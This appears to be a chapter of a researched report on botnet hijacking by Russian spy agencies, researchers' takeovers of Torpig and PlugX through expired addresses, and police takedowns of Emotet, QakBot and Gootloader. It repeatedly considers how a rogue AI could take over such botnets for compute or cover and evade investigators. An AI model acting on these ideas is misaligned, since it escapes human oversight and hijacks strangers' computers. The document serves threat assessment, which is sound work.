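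### Turla and the abandoned Andromeda addresses

Turla is a hacking group that has spied on governments and embassies since at least 2004. Britain and the United States attribute it to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. In September 2022 the security company Mandiant found spying tools on a computer in Ukraine that it associated with Turla. The tools had arrived through Andromeda, an off-the-shelf criminal program that was widespread in the early 2010s.

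The infection began in December 2021, when someone at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in an infected USB stick and clicked on what looked like a folder. This installed Andromeda, which began contacting the web addresses its operators had once used to send it orders. This version was more than eight years old, and several of the addresses had expired. On 19 January 2022, somebody re-registered one of them without revealing their name. Mandiant concluded that the same intruder had re-registered at least three. The computer was infected about a month before the earliest known re-registration, so Turla probably had nothing to do with the original infection.

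For months the infected computer kept connecting to its command server, and little else happened. On 6 September 2022 the intruder sent it a reconnaissance program, and two days later a backdoor. About 15 minutes after that, the intruder began stealing documents, taking only files from 2021 or later. The intruder also mistyped a command and had to enter it again, which suggested to Mandiant that a person was doing the work by hand.

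Mandiant didn't estimate how many machines were still contacting the reclaimed addresses. It identified several such machines but saw only one receive Turla's tools. Mandiant was finding Andromeda in many industries at the time, but it saw the suspected Turla tools only in Ukraine. The servers behind the addresses ran for a few days at a time and then went offline for weeks.

John Hultquist, Mandiant's head of threat intelligence, explained why using someone else's malware appealed to Turla in CyberScoop's *Notorious Russian hacking group appears to resurface with fresh cyberattacks on Ukraine*. Turla had spread malware on USB sticks before, which is conspicuous because the malware infects whoever uses the stick. This time someone else's program did the spreading, and Turla only had to pick the victims it wanted.

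Researchers also register lapsed addresses to study botnets. Mandiant's Tyler McLellan said in Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections* that he had seen hacking groups register each other's lapsed addresses, but had never seen one deliver malware to the other's victims. He added that Andromeda keeps spreading, although probably nobody operates it any more, because an infected computer copies it to every clean USB stick plugged into it. Its bots evidently accepted orders from whoever held the address. All this took little money or skill, but Turla needed luck because it couldn't choose who would plug in an infected stick.

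### Moobot and Russian military intelligence

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, used criminals' bots to hide its attacks on other people. It was not interested in what the infected devices contained.

The devices were mostly home and small-office routers made by Ubiquiti. Their owners had never changed the factory password, which let criminals infect them with Moobot, a descendant of Mirai. Hackers from the GRU's Unit 26165, also known as APT28, Fancy Bear and Pawn Storm, then installed their own programs. The Justice Department said in February 2024 that the GRU had turned the botnet into a "global cyber espionage platform", and contrasted the case with earlier networks that Russian services had built from scratch. Trend Micro's *Router Roulette* traces the criminal botnet back to at least 2016 and dates the GRU's arrival to April 2022.

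The criminals had installed a poorly protected backdoor on each router, and Trend Micro thinks the GRU most likely guessed the password. If so, the GRU entered the routers one at a time and never needed the criminals' command server. The criminals kept using the routers too. The backdoor may not have saved the GRU much work. The FBI's *Russian Cyber Actors Use Compromised Routers to Facilitate Cyber Operations* (2024), written with the National Security Agency and agencies from ten other countries, mentions that the GRU also got in with factory passwords. Anyone who can do that doesn't need Moobot, so the GRU may have chosen these routers partly because criminals were already using them.

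According to the FBI, the GRU used the routers to relay its traffic, host fake login pages, collect passwords and send orders to malware on other people's computers. Some routers ran a program that checked whether stolen webmail passwords worked. The targets included governments, armed forces and energy companies in eleven countries, among them Poland, Turkey and the United States, as well as many individuals in Ukraine. The GRU chose these victims carefully, but it could use routers on almost any home connection.

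The Justice Department's announcement referred to hundreds of routers, but an FBI official quoted in it said there were over a thousand worldwide. Both figures are far smaller than the millions of bots in Kimwolf or Badbox 2.0.

Trend Micro found that the GRU also had to share some of the routers with two other groups, the original criminals and a second gang whose malware turned the devices into residential proxies. None of the three seems to have driven the others out. Relaying a stolen password takes almost no capacity, so they had less reason to fight than cryptocurrency miners do. A rogue AI that wanted only cover could probably share a router in the same way, but one that wanted compute would have the same reason to fight as the miners.

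Trend Micro had been following the GRU's Unit 26165 for a decade, and a private company and the Ukrainian government had published warnings about its recent activity before the FBI acted. The FBI recovered detailed logs that the GRU's tools had kept on the routers. On 26 January 2024, with a court's permission, the FBI used Moobot to copy and delete the malicious files. It also changed the routers' settings to block remote management. One American official called this a "two-for-one operation" because it disrupted both spies and criminals.

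The operation did not completely stop either the criminals or the GRU. In early February the criminals moved some of the surviving bots to a new command server. Trend Micro saw the GRU using one router in attacks on 6 and 8 February, and found more than 350 infected data-centre servers that the operation had not cleaned. The Justice Department warned that an owner who reset a router without changing the factory password would leave it open to reinfection.

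The arrangement hurt the second gang, because Trend Micro's interest in the GRU led it to the gang's own botnet, which had more than 20,000 devices by October 2024. Criminals who share machines with a spy agency may attract investigators who would otherwise have ignored them, and an AI that did the same would run the same risk.

### Secret Blizzard and Amadey

Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) estimates that Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, used the tools or servers of at least six other hacking groups over seven years, some criminal and some spying for other states.

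In March and April 2024, Secret Blizzard used Amadey, a botnet program whose criminal users mostly install cryptocurrency miners. Amadey had infected numerous computers around the world, and a Microsoft follow-up published in December 2024 described how the group narrowed them down. It first used Amadey to place a small program that contacted the group's own server. It then sent computers that looked interesting a survey tool, which reported on their files, settings and network. One sign that a computer was of interest was a connection through Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line units commonly use. The group installed its backdoors only if the survey was promising. Microsoft didn't publish the number of victims, but described them as specifically selected devices associated with the Ukrainian military.

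Microsoft couldn't tell whether Secret Blizzard had paid for access to Amadey, which its developers sell as a service, or had broken into the control panels. The group built its own server's address into the program it sent out, which may mean that it had no direct control over Amadey's command server. That would be true of a paying customer, but also of an intruder who had got into only part of the system. The distinction hardly matters to a spy agency, which has both money and skill, but it could matter to a rogue AI, which might have the skill to break in but no money to buy access.

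Several of the computers had Microsoft's antivirus program switched off when they were infected, so Microsoft noticed the backdoors only weeks or months later.

Better evidence of a break-in comes from another of the group's operations, although the victims were spies, not criminals. From November 2022, Secret Blizzard had access to the command servers of a Pakistan-based espionage group, though Microsoft doesn't know how it first got in. It used those servers to install its own backdoors on Afghan government computers that the Pakistan-based group had already infected, including some in the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate.

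In India, Secret Blizzard mostly stayed on the Pakistan-based group's command servers, where it targeted documents the group had stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Access to a command server can therefore be valuable even to someone who never sends an order to a bot. Microsoft suggested that Russian politics or a division of labour within the FSB might explain why Secret Blizzard treated the two countries differently, or that Microsoft might have missed some of the activity.

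### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the security company ESET found Turla sharing machines with Gamaredon, another FSB group. Gamaredon infects hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines, mostly in Ukraine. Over 18 months ESET detected Turla on seven Ukrainian machines. On one of them, a Gamaredon program had restarted Turla's backdoor, possibly because the backdoor had crashed. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools installed the backdoor on other machines.

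ESET considered it very likely that Gamaredon had given Turla access. Both groups belong to the FSB, and the branches behind them have long worked together. Turla could also have hijacked Gamaredon's infections, since the malware contained a credential that would let anyone who found it change the malware's instructions. ESET thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Gamaredon might also have had its own copy of Turla's backdoor, but ESET doubted that such a noisy group would use it so sparingly. Gamaredon isn't a criminal gang, but the case shows how hard it is to tell whether access was shared or stolen. The technical traces would look much the same, so ESET relied partly on what it knew about the FSB.

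In 2026 the Justice Department disrupted another network of home and small-office routers belonging to Unit 26165, and this time it said the unit had compromised the routers itself. The FBI dated the activity to 2024 or earlier. Sandworm, a different GRU group, had also built its own router botnets, which the FBI disrupted in 2018 and 2022. So the GRU can build botnets without criminals' infections, but it uses those infections when convenient.

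### Cover and confused attribution

Existing criminal infections give state hackers good cover because defenders see so many of them. A company that finds Andromeda on an office computer will probably treat it as an old nuisance rather than a sign of espionage. Mandiant warned that overworked defenders may be especially likely to overlook older malware. The GRU's traffic on the Moobot routers mixed with pharmaceutical spam and other ordinary crime. Secret Blizzard gave some of its files names like those the Pakistan-based group used, possibly so that anyone who found them would blame that group.

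This cover hid the break-ins better than it hid what came afterwards. Turla held an Andromeda address for almost eight months before it sent its tools to the Ukrainian computer, and Mandiant discovered the operation that same month. Analysts linked the Andromeda, Amadey and Gamaredon cases to Turla largely through tools they already associated with the group. An AI that wrote new tools for every operation wouldn't leave that evidence. A spy agency that used a botnet and left nothing distinctive behind would also avoid being identified this way, since the victims would blame ordinary criminals.

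Even when investigators recognise the tools, they may not be able to tell who used them. Kaspersky (2023) reported that Tomiris, a Russian-speaking group that gathers intelligence in Central Asia, was using malware that researchers had previously linked to Turla. Kaspersky attributed Mandiant's Ukrainian case to Tomiris with "medium confidence", according to CISO2CISO. Part of the argument was that Tomiris also targets the Russian government, which would be odd for a Russian state group.

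Microsoft has instead attributed the overlap to Turla using Tomiris's backdoor in 2022. *STOCKSTAY Another Day* (Jones, 2026), an analysis for Google of a newer Turla backdoor, still credits Turla with hijacking old criminal botnets in Ukraine. Google owns Mandiant, so this isn't an independent opinion. The companies disagree even though they specialise in this work and have studied these groups for years.

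An AI on a criminal botnet could benefit from the same confusion without trying. Investigators who found unexplained activity there would suspect the operator first, then the operator's customers, and then perhaps several governments. They might take a long time to consider an AI. But they could cut off its access without identifying it. The FBI's operation blocked both the GRU and the criminals from the routers, and it would have blocked anyone else who relied on the same access.

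### How much effort it saved

Microsoft assesses that borrowing from other hackers gives Secret Blizzard footholds "with relatively minimal effort". CyberScoop reported Google's view that limited resources and operational demands have pushed Russian spies towards free or publicly available malware. According to The Record, the same Google report named Turla and three other Russian groups that had exploited information or access obtained by criminals.

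Using criminals' infections has drawbacks. Criminals infect whomever they can, so the machines may not hold anything a spy wants. A careless criminal can also set off an alarm that exposes the spy. Microsoft adds that the approach is less useful against well-defended networks, where defenders are likely to catch both intruders. It calls the practice "somewhat unusual" among hackers in general, and even Secret Blizzard more often gets in by other means, such as deceptive emails and attacks on servers. If the benefits far outweighed the drawbacks, experienced groups would presumably do it more often.

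That argument is weaker for an AI. Spies need particular victims, and most botnets don't contain them. An AI looking for processing power could use any machine with suitable hardware, whoever owned it, so it might find borrowing a botnet worthwhile more often than Turla does.

### How far the comparison with an AI goes

All of these operations were small. Mandiant saw Turla use one computer, and ESET found the group on seven. Turla used the big botnets mainly to search for a few valuable machines. For a spy, a single computer with the right documents can justify months of work. An AI that needed compute would gain almost nothing from seven office computers.

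The GRU's use of Moobot is a closer parallel, at least for an AI that already had somewhere to run. A few hundred routers, or perhaps a thousand, helped hide a military intelligence unit for 21 months before the FBI intervened. An AI with similar needs wouldn't have to capture millions of devices.

Turla and the GRU also needed employees to read the survey results and choose which computers to pursue, and at Turla someone apparently typed the commands. An AI could do much of this work itself, on many more machines at once. Turla may have been selective because it lacked staff or because it wanted to stay hidden, so it is unclear how much difference this would make. An AI that pursued every promising machine would be much easier to notice.

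An AI couldn't easily replace the protection of a state. Russia has given sanctuary even to criminal hackers, as SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, points out, and its own intelligence officers have even less to fear at home. When Unit 26165 lost access to many of its routers in January 2024, it could carry on from its offices. Turla and the GRU also had other servers of their own, which they used to receive stolen data and control their malware. A rogue AI would have to pay for such servers or break into them, and keep them running while investigators looked for them. If it was also running on one of those servers, it could lose much more from a single seizure than the GRU did.

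On the other hand, a rogue AI might not need a spy agency's skill to get access, because in most of these cases access depended mostly on what the criminals had neglected or were willing to sell. Turla registered an expired address, the GRU probably guessed a weak password, and Secret Blizzard may have paid for Amadey. The break-in at the Pakistan-based group was probably the hardest, and no outsider has explained how it was done.

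## Researchers who took over Torpig and PlugX

Turla got its tools onto a Ukrainian computer by registering a web address that criminals had let expire. Security researchers have used the same method on much larger networks and published far more about the results than any spy agency would. In one case, a French company paid $7 for an abandoned address and found that infected computers all over the world were still contacting it for instructions.

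### How an address can cost an operator a botnet

A bot finds its command server through either a web address or a numerical internet address, both of which operators rent. A web address comes from a registrar, usually for a year at a time, and a numerical one generally comes with a rented server. If an operator stops paying, the bots will contact whoever rents the address next. Many bots check only that a reply has the right format, so they will accept replies from the new renter.

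Some operators avoid depending on a single web address by giving their bots a formula that generates a new list of addresses from the date. Each bot tries the addresses in order until one responds correctly. The operator needs to register only one, and can move to the next if the authorities block it. But anyone who extracts the formula from a copy of the malware can predict future addresses and register them first. In April 2024 the Chinese research group XLab noticed that some of the 32 addresses used by RapperBot, an active DDoS botnet, were unregistered. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* describes how the group registered several of them to estimate the botnet's size.

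Operators can make this kind of takeover very expensive by having their malware generate more addresses. Later versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 a day, and *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) estimates that buying all of them for a year would have cost between $91 million and $183 million. The researchers had just taken over Torpig, which used a much shorter list.

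### Ten days with Torpig

Torpig stole passwords and bank details from Windows computers. Its operators were still running it in January 2009, but they seldom registered its addresses far in advance. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out the formula that generated them and registered the addresses for the three weeks from 25 January. When they switched on their server six days early, 359 infected computers contacted it immediately, probably because their clocks were wrong.

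Over the next ten days, 182,800 infected machines contacted the server and sent it almost 70 gigabytes of data. The data included 1,660 credit and debit card numbers and logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The researchers estimated that the financial data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million, a wide range that mainly reflects uncertainty about black-market prices.

The addresses gave the researchers only partial control of the machines. Torpig had arrived through Mebroot, a program that installed and updated other malware. Mebroot had its own command servers and much stronger encryption, and the criminals never lost control of it. The researchers could have changed Torpig's settings, including the fake forms it showed to bank customers, but the operators could replace Torpig altogether. On 4 February the operators sent out a version with a different formula, which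 ended the takeover. The researchers couldn't explain why they had waited so long.

Torpig's operators kept infecting computers while the researchers controlled the botnet. About 49,000 of the machines became infected during those ten days, mostly through legitimate websites that criminals had tampered with, and these new bots reported to the researchers. Whoever captures a live botnet also gains the machines its operators go on to infect, until the operators stop or regain control.

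An AI running on Torpig's machines would have lost them without warning after ten days. It might have used them to hide its traffic, since Torpig turned every machine into a proxy, but outsiders could connect directly to only about a fifth of them.

The takeover did Torpig little harm. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* that about 50,000 infected machines were online at any one time in November 2009, roughly as many as during the takeover. A few months after the takeover, the operators also gave Torpig the same protection as Mebroot, which made Torpig's command server harder to imitate. This may have been a reaction to the researchers or a routine update.

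Other operators have fought back more openly. Bigpanzi, a criminal group, infected TV boxes, mostly in Brazil, with malware called Pandoraspear. When two of its nine control addresses expired, XLab registered them and saw 170,000 active bots at the peak. According to EM360Tech, the group flooded those addresses with traffic to force them offline and altered files on the infected boxes. XLab reported in its slides for the security conference Botconf (2025) that it was seeing fewer bots. Bigpanzi could fight back because it could still reach its boxes in other ways.

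### Counting the machines

Torpig also gave researchers a rare chance to check the usual method of counting bots by internet address. Each bot sent an identifier based on its hard disk, which stayed the same when its address changed. The 182,800 machines used 1,247,642 addresses, almost seven each, and one machine changed address 694 times in ten days. Infected machines averaged 13 addresses each in Germany and about three in the United States, because internet providers differ widely in how often they reassign addresses. Counting addresses made Italy and Germany look the worst affected, but the United States had the most infected machines.

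Counting addresses can also make a botnet look smaller than it is, because computers on the same connection share an address. In one group of private networks, the researchers found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses.

Counting IP addresses gives a better estimate of the number of machines over a short period, because fewer machines change address. The number of Torpig addresses was within 1.3% of the number of machines over an hour, but the difference was 36.5% over a day. However, an hourly count misses computers that are switched off. Torpig had 182,800 machines over ten days and about 49,000 at any given moment. The smaller figure would matter more to somebody who wanted to use the machines.

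In *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, Böck, Levin and colleagues correct counts taken over longer periods by using data on how long each provider lets its customers keep an address. If every address lasts *d* days and the study lasts *T* days, a machine infected throughout will show up under (*T* + *d*)/*d* addresses on average. For example, if addresses change daily, a 28-day study will record 29 addresses for each machine, so the researchers would divide the count by 29. In practice, they average over the different durations at each provider.

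They tested the method on part of a Mirai dataset from February 2018. They estimated that 37,389 addresses seen over 28 days belonged to about 8,654 machines, of which roughly 3,000 were active on an average day. The method can't distinguish machines that share an address. It also lacked good data for most providers at the time, and they could use only about 4% of the addresses in the dataset.

### PlugX for seven dollars

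Chinese state hackers have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since at least 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda produced a version that copied itself onto USB sticks to reach computers that weren't connected to the internet. It spread around the world, and SecurityWeek reported that its operators eventually lost control of it.

In March 2023 the security company Sophos reported that every copy of this version contacted the same IP address. That September the French company Sekoia found that no server was answering at the address, and acquired it for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports about 1,000 requests a second. Sekoia had expected the few thousand victims its sinkholes usually attract, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. Over six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses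 contacted its sinkhole.

As with Torpig, the total greatly exaggerates the number of machines. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses made contact on a typical day, so Aimé and Meslay called PlugX "essentially a small botnet". Nobody has published a reliable count of the computers behind those addresses.

Sekoia had much more power over these computers than the Santa Barbara researchers had over Torpig's. PlugX lets whoever runs its command server copy files and start programs, and this version could not check who that was. There was also nothing like Mebroot underneath it that would have let Mustang Panda easily take the machines back. Aimé and Meslay pointed out that anyone who acquired the server could have sent the bots any command. Sophos had published its findings six months before Sekoia acted, so others had time to think of taking over the server too.

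### How governments removed PlugX

Sekoia found two ways to clean the computers. It could use a command built into PlugX that made the malware delete itself, or it could send its own program, which also cleaned any infected USB stick plugged in at the time. The second method was more intrusive because it moved and deleted files on the stick. Neither could reach offline computers or sticks that weren't plugged in, so PlugX could spread again after a clean-up.

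Removing the malware from a computer was technically easy, since it took only a single reply from the server. But Sekoia worried about the legality of changing strangers' computers, so it left the decision to each country's authorities. It built a website where they could choose which of their networks to clean.

French prosecutors launched the operation on 18 July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, and ten did so. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to only 5,539 IP addresses. In a report that December, Sekoia said the small number of addresses was unsurprising because the countries that asked for removal weren't the most infected, and some had listed only particular networks (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024).

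In the United States the FBI needed a court's permission, which it obtained through nine successive warrants from August 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, written for the last warrant, states that the FBI's tests found that the deletion command did not affect the owner's files. The FBI did not ask to read or copy those files, but it asked to delay telling the owners because publicity might give the hackers a chance to change the malware on computers the FBI hadn't yet cleaned.

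The FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by the time the final warrant expired on 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Much of the gap is probably due to computers changing addresses, but the FBI still believed in December 2024 that many American computers were infected.

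The defenders controlled this version's only command server for almost a year before they began large-scale removal, and they never cleaned infected computers in most of the countries it had reached. Their caution protected the computers' owners, but it also means that a less scrupulous buyer in September 2023 would have had a long time to use those computers before any large-scale cleanup.

### More than 4,000 abandoned backdoors

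In January 2025 the security company watchTowr published a study of web shells, which are programs that hackers leave on a website's server so that they can control it later. Many hackers download these tools for free, and some of the tools had a hidden feature that reported to their developers where each copy was installed. Some of these developers had then let the web addresses that received the reports expire.

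watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how the company collected old web shells, searched them for expired addresses and bought more than 40, at about $20 each. Reports arrived from more than 4,000 hacked systems, including Nigeria's Federal High Court, government sites in China and Bangladesh, and several universities. watchTowr called its method "mass-hacking-on-autopilot".

watchTowr called its access to these backdoors theoretical, though The Hacker News (2025) described them as hijacked. More than 3,900 of the hacked sites had the same type of backdoor, which often sent little more than the site's name. Some other backdoors also sent the password the hacker had chosen. watchTowr only recorded what arrived, so nobody knows how many servers it could have controlled. It had no single panel for giving orders to all of them and might have had to log in to many of them separately.

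The study is more worrying as evidence that careless operators can be found by systematic searching. Turla's success with Andromeda depended on luck, but watchTowr searched a large collection of old malware for operators who had been careless. That takes patience and some programming, both of which an AI could easily supply.

### What the researchers would not do

The Santa Barbara researchers made it a rule to do as little harm as possible to the victims and to collect enough information to warn them. Their server acknowledged each bot's message but never sent new settings. They also decided against making Torpig uninstall itself, because they couldn't predict what that would do to a computer in a hospital, for example. They encrypted the stolen data and worked with internet providers, the FBI and the US Department of Defense to notify victims.

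The researchers hadn't asked their university's ethics board for approval beforehand, because they didn't expect to be studying people. They asked for it once they realised how much personal information they were receiving. A lawyer told them that receiving it might not count as wiretapping, because the infected computers had sent the data to the researchers' own server. But the victims were all over the world, and the law differs between countries.

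watchTowr also kept within the law by never sending code to the hacked servers. It later gave its addresses to the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs sinkholes, so that they wouldn't expire again and fall to someone else.

A rogue AI would have no reason to respect these limits. Running programs on thousands of infected computers attracts far more attention than logging their connections to a server, so the studies are a poor guide to how long an AI could keep control of a botnet it had taken over.

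### How much easier abandoned botnets make it

PlugX is the best evidence that existing infections could save a rogue AI a lot of work. The AI could have gained control of what were probably tens of thousands of Windows computers for $7, without breaking into anything. Taking over Torpig required more skill, and the researchers kept control for only ten days because the operators were still there to respond.

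Opportunities as good as PlugX seem to be rare. Sekoia has used the same method in other cases, but its sinkholes usually receive connections from only a few thousand victims. Abandoned botnets also tend to shrink, unless the malware spreads by itself, as PlugX and Andromeda do. A takeover also requires malware that accepts commands from whoever holds the address. Conficker's bots, for example, accepted only authenticated commands.

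An AI would also face competition for expired addresses. Researchers look for the ones that bots still use, and criminals buy others because an old address can seem more trustworthy than a new one. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that people registered about 65,000 previously used web addresses a day in the first half of 2026, a fifth of all new registrations. An AI that searched old malware more thoroughly than anyone else might still find addresses that others had missed.

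An AI would then depend on its address as much as the previous operator did. On 31 January 2009 a registrar suspended the Santa Barbara researchers' main Torpig address after an abuse complaint, and they kept receiving data only because they had a second one. The version of PlugX that Sekoia captured had no second address, so the hosting company could have cut an AI off from all its bots by closing one account.

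## How police took over Emotet and QakBot

The authorities removed PlugX through a server address that its operators had abandoned. Police have also taken over botnets that criminals were using every day, and used the botnets' own commands and updates to end the infections. They gained much firmer control than the Santa Barbara researchers had over Torpig, but they had the power to seize servers, obtain court orders and act in several countries at once.

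### Coreflood and the order to stop

The Coreflood malware infected more than two million Windows computers in almost a decade and recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. In April 2011 the US government seized its command servers and began answering the bots itself. An FBI official called these measures the first of their kind in the country, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*.

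Investigators seized five servers and the 29 web addresses that led bots to them. A federal court then let the government set up substitute servers that could tell bots in the United States to stop running. Dark Reading's *Coreflood botnet an attractive target for takedown for many reasons* reports that a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, provided servers based on the criminals' own code, which researchers had obtained. These servers could send only the "stop" command.

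Coreflood's bots accepted the stop command because the malware was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out that bots in many newer botnets would have checked that the command came from their operators. Even on Coreflood's bots, the command stopped the malware only until the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending it.

The seizure also stopped Coreflood's operators from sending out new versions, which they had done regularly to stay ahead of antivirus software, so antivirus companies could now catch up. Between 13 and 22 April, contacts from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% elsewhere, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The foreign computers never received the stop command, so the seizure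 and the antivirus updates probably caused most of the decline. The figures don't directly measure the number of infected computers, because a computer that restarts several times a day makes several contacts.

The stop command still helped some victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware wasn't running, the staff could investigate and repair the machines without rushing to stop them from leaking data.

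The government accepted strict limits on its Coreflood operation. WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011) reported that the government promised to record only where and when each bot made contact. Owners of infected computers could opt out of the stop command, and the FBI would uninstall Coreflood only if they agreed in writing. In later cases, the police removed malware without asking the owners.

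### The intruder who handed out GIFs

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later used it to get into companies' computers and charged other gangs to install their malware there. This malware was often ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Emotet's emails carried attachments that downloaded the malware from hacked websites. On 21 July 2020, soon after Emotet resumed following a five-month break, an unidentified intruder began replacing the malware on some of these sites with animated GIFs, so some victims who opened the attachments received a harmless picture instead. The sabotage affected about a quarter of Emotet's downloads, according to TechRadar's *A mysterious vigilante is sabotaging one of the world's most dangerous malware*.

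This may not have taken much skill. The year before, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had discovered that Emotet's operators distributed their malware in a very insecure way, as iTnews' *Mystery actor disrupts Emotet malware distribution botnet* reported.

Paganini (2020) explained in *Threat actors are hijacking the infamous Emotet botnet* that the intruder had access to the websites that distributed Emotet, but not to the computers it had already infected. Emotet's operators still controlled those computers. A malicious intruder might have diverted some of Emotet's future victims, but would have gained none of its existing bots.

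### Two years of preparation for one update

The police took much longer to reach the bots. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping Emotet's infrastructure, according to the agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reports that the operators used several hundred servers around the world.

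An FBI agent, Newman (2021), told a court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that the servers were arranged in three layers. Bots contacted the first layer, mostly web servers that the operators had hacked. These passed messages to a second layer, which the operators rented, and the second layer passed them to the control panels in the third. Every bot had a list of dozens of first-layer servers and tried them about every 15 minutes, so blocking a few would have achieved little.

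Authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took down Emotet in late January 2021. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands and that German authorities seized 17 more servers. Ukrainian police raided a home and identified two people they said had kept the infrastructure running.

The police needed some of the servers to stay online. On one of them, they replaced an Emotet update with their own file, and the bots downloaded it as they would any other update. The file gave the malware new encryption keys and a list of police servers. From then on, the bots connected to those servers, and the operators could no longer reach the bots.

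Investigators had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that were infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021. By April 2021, the police had redirected more than 50,000 systems, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. If the true number was close to 50,000, they captured only about one in 32 of the 1.6 million. Many of the others had probably lost the infection by then. A bot also had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive the file. Investigators thought more than 45,000 computers in the United States were still infected, but only about 2,000 of them had received the file by 19 February.

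The file was programmed to uninstall Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. German police said they had left the disabled malware in place until then to collect evidence and identify the affected systems, so that the owners could clean them properly. The file didn't remove anything that other gangs had installed through Emotet, so the owners still had to remove that themselves.

Emotet returned in November 2021. On the evening of the 14th, researchers saw another botnet, TrickBot, installing a new version of Emotet on computers TrickBot already controlled (cyber.wtf, *tl;dr*, 2021). In *Emotet Returns*, Duncan (2021) reported that new Emotet emails were sent the next day.

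TrickBot had survived separate operations by Microsoft and US Cyber Command in October 2020, and its operators had worked with Emotet's for years. Krebs on Security reported that Emotet's core group was widely thought to be in Russia. The police had taken the group's old bots, but it could start again using TrickBot's. A partner like that might be more useful to a newcomer such as a rogue AI than the skill to break into a control panel.

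### QakBot

QakBot had been spreading by email since 2008, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. An affidavit from the US Department of Justice (2023) describes how the FBI planned to take over the botnet. The FBI had identified about 700,000 computers worldwide with an active infection at some time between September 2022 and June 2023, 200,000 of them in the United States.

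The FBI had also gained access to computers that QakBot's operators used, which were far more useful to investigators than the bots. On them, investigators found records of fees the operators had received, tied to about $58 million in ransoms over 18 months. After one company paid a ransom of about $100,000, roughly $48,000 went to an address that a QakBot operator had provided.

QakBot also had three layers of servers, but the first consisted of victims' computers that ran an extra program to relay messages. The FBI couldn't seize these computers as it might seize rented servers, because they belonged to victims. Instead, it used the operators' encryption keys to send the relays a replacement program with a new key, which locked the operators out. The relays then sent all the other bots to an FBI server, where they downloaded a program that removed QakBot. Bots normally checked in every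 one to four minutes, so any online would soon receive it.

The US Justice Department announced the QakBot operation on 29 August 2023. Authorities in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia also took part. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the authorities confiscated 22 servers in the Netherlands and took six offline in France and eight in Germany. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the Americans seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

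Krebs on Security (2023) reported that by then the FBI had removed QakBot from tens of thousands of computers. That was well short of 700,000, but the removal was still under way, and the government had asked the court for 14 days to carry it out.

The announcement mentioned no arrests, and the people behind QakBot kept operating. Microsoft saw a small new QakBot campaign that December. In May 2025, American prosecutors charged the group's alleged leader, a Russian, and accused the group of continuing to break into companies by other means after the takedown.

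### Gootloader

The most recent case is Gootloader, which infected at least 25,000 computers from 2018 onwards. Its operators hacked websites and pushed them up the search results, so that people looking for something else would download the malware. They then sold ransomware gangs access to the infected computers, which the gangs used to attack at least 44 American victims, costing them about $28.8 million.

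On 12 November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that the authorities had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including some that hosted hacked websites. The Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports 681 cleaned websites and 218 seized web addresses across all the countries involved. One server can host many websites, so the American and Dutch figures may well be compatible.

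Here the police used their access mainly to clean the websites that spread the malware. The US announcement describes a slower process for infected computers, in which the Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to find and notify the owners. Six years earlier, the GIF intruder had also attacked Emotet through the websites that spread it, but couldn't seize the web addresses or ask internet providers for help.

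Gootloader was one of three targets that week. Greig (2026) reported in *DOJ* that the operation disrupted 235 servers and 257 web addresses in all. It was part of Operation Endgame, a long-running international campaign against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into companies.

### How a warrant can change a stranger's computer

In the United States, judges could traditionally issue search warrants mainly for property in their own districts. The Justice Department argued in 2013 that a large botnet would require warrants in all 94 federal districts at once, which it called impossible in practice. A 2016 change to Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024).

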